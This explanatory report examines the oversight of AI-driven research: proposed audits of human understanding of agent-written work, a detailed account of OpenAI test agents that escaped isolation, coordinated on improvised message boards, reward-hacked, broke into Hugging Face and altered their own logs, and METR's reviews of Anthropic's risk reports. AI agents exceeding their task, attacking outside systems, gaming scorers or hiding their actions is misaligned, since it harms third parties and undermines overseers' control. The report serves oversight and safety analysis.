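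Auditors can pick a contribution because it is important or new, or because of warning signs such as a team tripling its output while its review comments fall. They should also choose some at random. If a share f of all contributions would fail, and the auditors examine n of them at random, their chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance, and it takes 90 to reach 99%. Random audits are therefore good at detecting when a company has broadly lost track of its research, but could easily miss a single badly understood project.

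The auditors study the code, logs and records of decisions before they tell the team anything. They then call a meeting at short notice, which lasts perhaps 90 minutes and works like the oral examination for a doctorate. The researchers may use AI to find a file and put it on the screen, but not to analyse it or to answer questions. One person doesn't have to know everything, as long as somebody in the room can answer for each important part. The required depth depends on the topic:

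- *Deep understanding* covers the design, what the code does and why the team made the choices it made.
- *Familiarity* is enough for the main findings and the analysis of results.
- *Limited understanding* is acceptable for a model's inner workings and the root causes of its behaviour, which nobody in the field can fully explain.

The auditors grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and a single critical gap means a failure. The company must then pause the release of every system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team has filled the gap and the auditors have confirmed the fix. If the same department keeps failing, it loses its permission to release anything and the company must withdraw affected releases. A team can appeal, but the pause stays in force during the appeal. The company may not discipline individuals for failing.

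### How an audit might go

Suppose three researchers at an AI company want to change how it trains its next model. Their agents have found that small models improve if training repeats the best tenth of the documents three times. Another AI model grades the documents. The agents wrote nearly all the code and ran 200 experiments. The auditors choose to examine this change because the company is about to use it in a very expensive training run.

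They first ask why the recipe repeats documents three times. The team tried two, three and five repetitions, and five made the models recite passages word for word. This answer and the others on design are good.

An auditor then asks how the grader handles a document too long to read at once. The lead researcher says it splits the document into parts and averages the grades. The auditor asks to see the code, which grades only the first 4,000 words. A long document with a good opening and nonsense after it could therefore go into training three times, and nobody in the room knows how many such documents there are.

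The team fails because it gave a wrong answer about a central part of its own work. The company can't release a model trained with the recipe until the researchers have counted the affected documents, fixed the grader and shown the auditors that they now understand it. The team would probably have passed if the lead had known about the 4,000-word limit and said that the team had checked a sample of long documents and found few bad ones. Nobody has to explain why repeating good documents improves a model's arithmetic, because that falls under limited understanding.

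A team can pass with plainly flawed work. In one of Bodkin and colleagues' fictional cases, an engineer sees a strange result on one test, runs it again, gets a normal result and reports that one. The engineer logs the problem as unresolved but never enters it in the bug tracker, and can't justify leaving out the first run. The team still passes, with advice to be more rigorous, because the engineer understands what happened. Bodkin and colleagues want to separate ignorance from bad judgement, partly so that people have no reason to hide their mistakes. That is sensible, but a company would also need somebody to check whether the research is right. Epoch AI criticised Sol and Fable 5 for a rather similar practice, rerunning training and reporting the lucky results.

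### Would audits be worth the trouble?

Bodkin and colleagues haven't yet tried an audit at an AI company, but they propose a pilot of 22 audits over about three months. It would take roughly 1,000 hours of work from two full-time auditors and about 150 hours from the company's staff, not counting the time to train the auditors and set up their access. That is about seven hours of staff time per audit, which is very little for a company that spends billions on computing. It would be much harder to find auditors who understand frontier research well enough to ask the second question about the grader.

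The pilot wouldn't halt releases, which is the expensive part. A company in a close race might lose far more from a two-week pause than from all the meetings. Bodkin and colleagues say that companies have their own reasons to avoid losing track of their research, and that outside rules would be the strongest protection against pressure to weaken the audits.

Teams might also cram for the examination. The short notice and follow-up questions should make this difficult, and the auditors are supposed to judge what people understood when they approved the work, not what they have learned since. That could be hard to establish, because a bright researcher can learn a lot in three days. The promise not to punish individuals may not reassure someone whose failure would delay the company's next model.

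But some cramming for audits would do good. If researchers read their agents' code more carefully because an auditor might ask about it, the audits have achieved much of their purpose. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system's work more thoroughly.

A company might prefer to have AI systems do all the reviewing, since they can read every line, while 22 audits would cover very little of a large company's work. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate by itself, and that people should have to understand the work until somebody does. They are probably right for now, especially where the reviewer is another copy of the model that wrote the code. However, nobody has shown that human understanding is adequate either, and Bodkin and colleagues concede that their pilot couldn't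 settle this. If the auditors found no gaps, the staff may have understood everything, or the audit may have been unable to detect what they didn't know.

A company could compare the two methods by planting faults and counting how many are found by an AI reviewer and how many by people who have just passed an audit on the same work.

Even a team that understands the code perfectly might miss a hidden flaw. It could explain every step of a training recipe and still produce a model with aims nobody intended, because the audit doesn't require anyone to know why a model behaves as it does. Bodkin and colleagues accept this and describe audits as "an early warning and a safety brake". They want companies to combine audits with technical controls that limit what a misaligned system can do.

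Audits therefore address the verification view's concerns much better than they address the fear of losing control. The evidence on reading and understanding also fits the verification view better. People are commenting less on each line and learning less when AI does the work for them, which would be a problem even if every agent did exactly what its users asked.

Selsam connects the two fears, suggesting that models may soon slant the advice they give about alignment, if they aren't doing so already, while researchers come to rely on the same models to tell them what is happening in their experiments. Selsam presents the slanted advice as a fear and gives little evidence for it. An audit could test the reliance on models by having researchers explain their experiments without asking the model. Those who could do so would have some chance of noticing that an agent had tampered with the work,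 though perhaps not if the agent had hidden it well.

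## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

For eleven days in July 2026, OpenAI's security staff didn't know that agents taking an internal cybersecurity test on the company's research computers had got onto the internet, and that hundreds of them had broken into Hugging Face. The agents weren't designing or training a new model, so this wasn't recursive self-improvement. But testing is one stage of making a model, and OpenAI monitored this test so loosely that Hugging Face discovered the attack first.

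Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI, and the other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked on it as a contractor.

### A test with impossible questions

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each gives an agent a piece of software with a known weakness. The agent must use that weakness to break in and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. Agents were instructed that any other route would count as a failure.

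Many of the tasks have no solution because the weakness can't be exploited. The test's developers say this is true of 30–40% of the tasks, according to METR, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. OpenAI ran the test with its safety filters off to see what the models could do at their best. Some agents had large enough budgets to work for days.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The research model was about the same size as Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, but intended every agent in this test to work alone and without internet access.

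### From a missing file to another company's servers

The trouble began in training on 12 May, two months before the attack, when an agent needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note on an internal service that agents used for installing software: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents started finding notes like this and adding their own. By 26 May agents had used information from this improvised message board to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the board, as well as some cases of forbidden internet access.

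On 26 June agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the service. A security alert went off the next day. Responders traced it to the test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. It continued until the agents overloaded the service, which went down late on 4 July.

While restoring the service, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline, closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt it, which also wiped the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response didn't know about the board or understand what it meant that agents were communicating. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

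Agents were back on the internet the next day. That night, an agent with an impossible task started what became the main new message board by asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted these flags, but the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They spent the next several days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version did not have.

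Some of the agents thought Hugging Face might hold clues about the scorer, since it hosts datasets and records from similar tests. They got in by combining login credentials left exposed online with previously unknown software flaws. Over three days, OpenAI says, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems, and copied private data and four private collections of code.

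At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents suddenly stopped, including all 11 that METR's analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

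OpenAI's staff found out about the Hugging Face break-in only because the agents had also attacked OpenAI. On 19 July an alert about the software service led to an investigation, and that day agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

### Why the agents joined in

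METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board between 8 and 13 July. Nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to cooperate, but they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One agent with a large budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and began assigning work, sending around a tenth of all assignments while it was active. To avoid interfering with each other, the agents adopted terms such as HOLD and VETO. In many cases they followed these rules sensibly, but one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, and went ahead when none replied.

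Some agents with little budget left volunteered for experiments that could make them fail, so that others could learn how the scorer worked. Others pressed reluctant volunteers to keep their promises. One agent that still had a large budget hesitated to end its run early, but wrote "Sacrifice rational" after concluding that it already had almost no chance of passing.

METR used an AI system to sort the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have several reasons.

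| Reason the agent gave | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or credentials | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR didn't have time to check these labels closely. They are also based on what the agents wrote before acting, which may not fully explain why they acted. Still, it is fairly clear that most of these agents joined in to pass the test.

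Many also recognised that they were doing something their task didn't allow. One noted that attacking outside systems was out of scope, then continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face. When a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the hesitant agent took this as permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published with the technical report.

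A few agents refused to take part. One wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical. We won't." Agents also vetoed a proposal to email a researcher for access to a dataset because they considered it manipulative, although they were using a hacked computer at the time. But METR found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, and none of them went on to do it. One that had found exposed credentials decided reporting them wasn't its task.

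At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in small trials. They were trying to deceive the automatic scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to avoid detection by people. In one case, an agent labelled a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine diagnostic.

### Was the model just doing what it was told?

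Several experts initially thought the model had followed its instructions, including Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, who said it "was doing what it was asked." *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face* quotes Stamos but disagrees. Newport argued in July, in *Did OpenAI's new model go rogue?*, that there was no rogue agent, because systems taking this test are built to get around restrictions and hack into servers. Newport blamed OpenAI's sloppiness.

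Newport has a point about the agents' hacking skills. A company that trains a model to hack and then removes its safety filters shouldn't be surprised when it hacks. But the instructions allowed only one route into one piece of software, and many agents wrote that they were going beyond that. Newport was also writing before OpenAI disclosed the message board.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the case a textbook example of an AI pursuing success in ways its creators didn't intend. *Are we existentially threatened by the type of AI* says the likely cause is "score-seeking", or trying to get a high score from whatever is grading the current task, regardless of instructions or side effects. It distinguishes this from scheming, which serves a long-term plan.

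Score-seeking fits most of what METR found. It fits less well with the agents that sacrificed their own runs, although several of them believed they could no longer pass. OpenAI suspects that the agents' training in teamwork carried over to a setting where they were supposed to work alone.

### How training encouraged it

OpenAI reviewed the research model's training runs and found that agents probed the systems around them more as training went on. In one task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make it show a particular time, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent explored its computer, gave itself administrator rights and changed the time directly. It received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

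The sharing of data through unauthorised channels also rose sharply during one of these runs. Some of the training took place in May and June, while agents had access to the first message board and the internet. OpenAI thinks this experience probably made the agents more likely to think of using a message board when they took the test in July.

This resembles, on a small scale, the compounding that Favaro and Clark of Anthropic worry about. A fault in the training set-up became a habit in the model, and the habit caused more trouble. It happened during the development of one model, and people ran the training, so it doesn't show that AI systems would pass such habits on to successors they built. But on 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

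### What OpenAI could have caught

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on". The decision of 27 June is the hardest to defend, because responders already knew that agents were communicating and moving through the network. They may have seen hacking as normal in a hacking test, but OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. The response on 5 July dealt with a broken service and a software flaw but not with the agents' tendency to look for such flaws, so the agents found another within days.

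OpenAI says the safeguards it uses for customers would have detected the behaviour. This claim covers three kinds of safeguard, not all of which show that OpenAI was careless.

OpenAI's filters for dangerous requests would have flagged the agents' answers even if the agents had behaved perfectly, because ExploitGym's tasks require hacking. OpenAI couldn't have measured the models' full ability with those filters on.

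In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI gives to models in its commercial products also cut the rate at which agents compromised outside systems by more than a factor of 100. This suggests that the agents were acting more from a habit that depends heavily on the setting than from a fixed goal. But a hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven of the 700 attackers, and one agent's request for help was enough to start the main board.

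OpenAI looks worst on monitoring. It already had systems that read models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on most of its internal coding agents and many training runs, but not on these tests. Unlike the filters, these systems could have alerted staff without affecting the agents' scores. OpenAI says the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

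That is plausible, but METR's team did not check the claim, and OpenAI had improved its monitors after the incident using examples of the behaviour they were supposed to catch. The claim would be more convincing if the monitors also caught a kind of misbehaviour their designers hadn't already seen.

People could have caught it too. EHO Musings, a newsletter, argues that a progress summary every 24 hours would have revealed that agents had got their flags by cheating and were trying to deceive the scorer. OpenAI might not have needed to check many agents. METR says only that there were tens of thousands. If there were 30,000, and 1,200 of them used the board, checking 75 agents' records at random would have given OpenAI a 95% chance of including at least one that used it.

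The chance would have been much lower on the first evening, when few agents had joined. Many records also run to millions of tokens, so people would have needed AI systems to do most of the reading. Even so, this check would have taken few resources compared with running the test.

### How OpenAI's account changed

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that on 21 July OpenAI presented the break-in mainly as a security incident during a test in which it had intentionally reduced its safeguards. OpenAI said the models had acted only to solve the test. Hugging Face's findings supported part of this. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report: the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

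OpenAI revealed the message board on 5 August, at a security conference. It also amended its public statement several times. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach lists changes such as the disclosure that agents had used four accounts on outside services. Dubach doesn't hold the amendments against OpenAI, because a dated correction lets readers see what a company knew and when.

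By 26 August OpenAI was calling the behaviour misaligned. In its shorter account, it gave four causes: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. According to CyberScoop (2026), OpenAI now saw the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said its models were reaching a level that "could allow for real loss of control".

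The technical report is more reassuring in places, attributing the behaviour to an "outlier scenario" and a rare combination of events. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own finding that the relevant habits grew during training. Several OpenAI researchers also told METR that these models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May.

### What OpenAI promised to change

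OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as Sol. Staff receive severe alerts at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to halt whole classes of tests at once and is separating risky tests from the internet with several independent barriers.

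The 30-minute rule may be the most useful of these changes. On 27 June, staff let the test continue although they hadn't worked out what the agents were doing. Under the new rule, that uncertainty would be a reason to stop the test.

OpenAI is also changing how it trains models. It wants to reward agents for stopping when they recognise that a task is broken, and to teach them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. At the end of August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Mowshowitz quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling the journalist Alex Heath that the company was slowing its training because unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

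*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical review, argues that OpenAI mistakes treating the symptoms of misalignment for reducing the misalignment itself. An agent that behaves well because it is being monitored, or because it has been told to stay within bounds, may still have the same tendencies. The review adds that the growing problems in training were "not that hidden".

The new training is more likely to change those tendencies. But if OpenAI rewards agents whenever a grader sees no misbehaviour, some may learn to avoid the grader's attention, which the agents in this incident had already spent days trying to do.

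OpenAI's report also leaves out much about the people involved. It says that an internal team saw warning signs in late May, but not whom the team told or why nothing happened. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such signs. The report doesn't discuss whether commercial haste played a part, or address a Reuters report, which *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face* cites, that monitoring systems became disconnected in separate tests.

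### What outsiders could learn in six days

The outside investigators couldn't fill these gaps because their agreement with OpenAI covered only 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators saw date from that week. The agreement didn't cover the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or the company's safeguards and response.

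The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. For the first two visits, they had records from about 285 agents, which OpenAI had selected and which covered only around 30% of the activity related to the attack. They said so in their draft, and OpenAI invited them back and gave them roughly 1,200 records chosen by a simple search. They learned only on this third visit that some agents had altered their records, which was one of the report's main findings.

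No one could have read all of this material in the time available, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to do most of the analysis. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. Sol's summaries often adopted the point of view of the agents it was examining, and one didn't state explicitly that an agent had plainly been deceptive. The investigators found no case of Sol lying to them, but aren't confident that they would have noticed.

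OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 and withheld some details of how it had trained the research model. The investigators say that, apart from a few places marked in their report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators again.

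Even so, the main events are well supported, because the message board, Hugging Face's own evidence and the agents' records broadly agree. More detailed claims, such as how many agents had a particular motive, depend much more on Sol's judgement.

### What the case says about control

The agents kept working towards something outside their task, got around barriers and tried to hide their cheating from the scorer, which goes well beyond giving wrong answers. This is direct evidence that AI systems can pursue aims nobody intended. But the aim was narrow. Neither report describes an agent trying to copy its model to another company's computers or to resist being switched off, and the coordinators seem to have had no plan beyond the test.

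Competent checking would very probably have prevented the break-in, because staff had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet six weeks earlier, and OpenAI already had suitable monitors. This supports the verification view about as strongly as a single case can. The agents' behaviour was still dangerous, because without it a lapse in monitoring would have had few consequences.

The same checks may not work as well on a more capable model. OpenAI says these agents were "highly explicit" about their deception in their chains of thought, which the agents seem to have assumed the scorer wouldn't read. A model that reasoned less openly would be harder to catch. OpenAI had also tested the isolated environment before the agents found new ways out of it. Records that agents can't reach, such as a log of network traffic kept on a separate system, should be more reliable because they don't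 depend on a model reasoning openly.

OpenAI's staff began shutting down the test on the day of the 19 July alert. By 23 July they reported that they had shut down all work using that family of models, though they found one more copy running on 29 July. People could therefore still stop the agents, and in that sense had not lost control. But for eleven days they hadn't known there was anything to stop, and they couldn't undo the copying of Hugging Face's private data.

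Agents could interfere with the development of a successor for equally narrow reasons. During the July test, one agent replaced a trusted file in OpenAI's testing system with its own version to make its task easier. OpenAI found no sign that any other test used the file. If an agent did the same to training data to get a better score, the next model could be trained on the altered data, even though the agent was not trying to influence that model.

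## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

OpenAI's staff worked out what their agents had done only after the attack on Hugging Face. In a risk report, a company tries to judge the danger before anything goes wrong, and publishes its argument for how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. METR published three reviews of parts of Anthropic's risk reports between May and November 2026. It agreed each time that the risk was low, but found serious weaknesses in how Anthropic had reached that conclusion or explained it to the public.

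### What a risk report argues

Anthropic started with a practice run in October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

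Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is more ambitious. Its 186 pages cover misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and the production of chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment part rests on eight claims. The main ones are that the models probably have no strong abilities they could be hiding, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, that severe and pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop most of what remained.

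Nobody can check these claims the way Lean checks a proof. To argue that hidden misalignment is very unlikely, Anthropic relies on its experience with earlier models, how it trained the current ones, and tests of their behaviour. It acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, but a model's opinion on whether models like it are safe is weak evidence.

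### The threshold for faster progress

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the rules for these reports and covers how the company selects outside reviewers and what access they get. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a voluntary framework. It sets thresholds, levels of capability or progress that call for more caution, and Anthropic has plans for what to do when it reaches them.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can meet its threshold for automated research in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for progress to reach twice the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest pace it has sustained without such help.

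A doubling meets the threshold only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it, though not necessarily all, and the trend looks likely to bring even more acceleration if it continues. If Anthropic doubled its pace just by buying more computers, it wouldn't meet the threshold. Making each researcher twice as productive with AI wouldn't be enough either.

### February: a survey of sixteen people

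In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its main reason was that Opus 4.6 could not do all of the research by itself and was not very close to doing so. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy to reveal the model's limits, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

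METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticizes this survey. On the most important question, employees judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as sixteen who put it at zero. Even a unanimous result would therefore have been poor evidence that the risk was very low.

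Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR discovered that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

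One miscounted answer hardly changes the result. The selective follow-up may matter more, since employees could feel pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct conversation. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic also told employees at the start of the survey that it was a main input for deciding whether the model needed a higher safety level, and described the capabilities in one table as ones "that we don't expect to see". METR considered this wording a minor problem. It had more doubt about whether people could judge AI's effect on their work at all, since the developers in its earlier trial had misjudged it.

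METR also objected to the step from the survey to the conclusion. Opus 4.6's successor might speed up progress enormously without fully automating research, for example if agents did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the overall direction. By October METR thought Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed with people still directing the work, which made the objection plausible.

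METR also wanted Anthropic to argue explicitly for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields. Anthropic had assumed that if its models couldn't automate AI research, they couldn't automate dangerous research in biology or cybersecurity either. METR thought this was probably right but that Anthropic should support it with evidence, such as comparisons between AI systems and human experts in each field.

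METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly for reasons that weren't in Anthropic's report. People had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible account of it automating a dangerous field, and METR had its own test results. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report.

That was a sensible way to judge a public model, but it wouldn't work for a model that only Anthropic's staff can use, because the public wouldn't have spent months using it. When METR published its review on 8 May (date from METR's *Updates*), Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover.

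METR suggested that in future surveys Anthropic ask more people, use neutral wording and let respondents give a probability below 1%. It also suggested tracking things that change before test scores do, such as how much computing power Anthropic needs to reach a given result and how much it spends on research.

### August: "not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August report covers its models as of 15 July. The company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was less confident than before that it was still below the threshold. One reason, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, was that Anthropic's clearest tests no longer registered improvements.

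METR read a more detailed private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the figures for one leading indicator.

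The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But it would also have been true of a speed-up of 1.2, which would have called for a much calmer response. At 1.97 times the old rate, Anthropic would make what used to be a year's progress in about 185 days, compared with about 182.5 days at this indicator's threshold of double the old rate.

No one can measure the pace of AI research that precisely. Suppose the estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.2 (an invented figure) and was equally likely to be too high or too low. The chance that the true factor was at least 2 would then be about 44%. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance somewhat, but not to as low as "not yet" implies. METR suggested that calling the speed-up roughly two would have been more informative, and that seems right.

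In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Zinner notes, though, that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not yet done so. They also had to judge how much of the speed-up came from AI. Anthropic was fairly confident that other factors explained the acceleration in 2025, but believed AI had become a key reason the faster trend continued.

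A near miss matters more for an early warning than for most limits, so a company that might well have crossed such a threshold has good reason to act as if it had. If Anthropic takes extra precautions a few months early, it loses some time and money, but if it takes them a few months late, faster and less visible research will already have produced the next models.

Outsiders could not have calculated 1.97 from the public report or learned from it how close the estimate was, so private access made a real difference here. But METR did not publish the figure until 5 November, 16 weeks after the models were assessed.

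### October: low risk because the models are limited

Anthropic had also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. "Model 2" was an internal model that appeared stronger than anything Anthropic had released.

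Anthropic was candid in its August report about some of its own lapses. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz discusses several, including a production training run in which Anthropic trained directly on misaligned behaviour, and an instance in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which they agreed that the risk was probably low. They thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Based on examples that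 Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This review was fairly light because the researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. METR had done a more direct check in March, when one of its staff spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Trying to break a safeguard is a better check than reading the company's description of it, though METR tested only some of the monitoring systems.

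A simplified calculation shows how much depends on limited ability. Suppose a catastrophe needs a model to be seriously misaligned, capable enough to do great harm, and able to get past the safeguards:

risk = chance of misalignment × chance it is capable enough × chance the safeguards fail

With invented values of 5%, 2% and 30%, the risk is 0.03%, mainly because the second value, the probability that the model is capable enough, is so small. If a later model were 80% likely to be capable enough and the other two values stayed the same, the risk would be 1.2%, or 40 times as high.

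To bring it back to 0.03%, Anthropic would have to reduce the other two chances sharply, for example to 1% for misalignment and 3.75% for the safeguards failing. It might have to reduce them even further, since a more capable model would probably also be better at getting past safeguards.

Automated research is meant to make models more capable. If Anthropic justifies it mainly by what its models can't yet do, that justification weakens as the research succeeds. The same applies to the February report, in which Anthropic argued from Opus 4.6's inability to replace researchers. Such an argument can be sound for the current model, but it needs an expiry date, which will come sooner if the research speeds up.

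The other two numbers are much harder to establish. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report their models' results on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has just taught the models to game those tests. Cotra worries that people have started talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before companies make claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute.

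Cotra has a point, but some claims in the risk reports are already specific enough to check. METR didn't need a theory of misalignment to establish that a survey had a missing answer, or that an indicator implied 1.97 rather than a lower number.

### November: meeting the threshold by expectation

Anthropic announced in a document for investors that it had met the threshold. When it filed to sell shares on 26 October, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. In the 10 November version, it said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed in current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

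One day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Under the policy, Anthropic can meet the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling.

Counting expected acceleration makes sense because test scores rise only some time after research speeds up, and a company that waited for clear scores would always act late. But expectations give outsiders less to examine. When METR disagreed with Anthropic about July, both were looking at progress that had already appeared in the data. Anthropic's filing omits which future models it has in mind, and how much acceleration it expects from them and when. Anthropic also redacted such forecasts from METR's assessment.

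The policy includes several plans for a company at this threshold:

- Anthropic wants to record all critical AI development activity and have AI systems search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. It calls this "eyes on everything".
- It plans ambitious research on security and systematic alignment assessments, in which researchers study models' inner workings and try to provoke bad behaviour.
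- Its own tests of the safeguards on released models should become better at finding ways around them than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes together.
- Its risk reports should describe progress on all this, and outside reviewers should examine them.

The first plan, if Anthropic carries it out properly, would address a concern in the company's own filing that it may lose visibility over processes that people then struggle to understand and control. But the plan has the same weakness as the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, because both depend on AI systems reporting honestly on other AI systems.

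These measures do not include a pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic's earlier policy required it to stop training a model that reached certain thresholds unless it could be certain the model would be safe. The company dropped this pledge in February. The current policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". After announcing that it had met the threshold, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications and would publish further reports.

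### Did outside review work?

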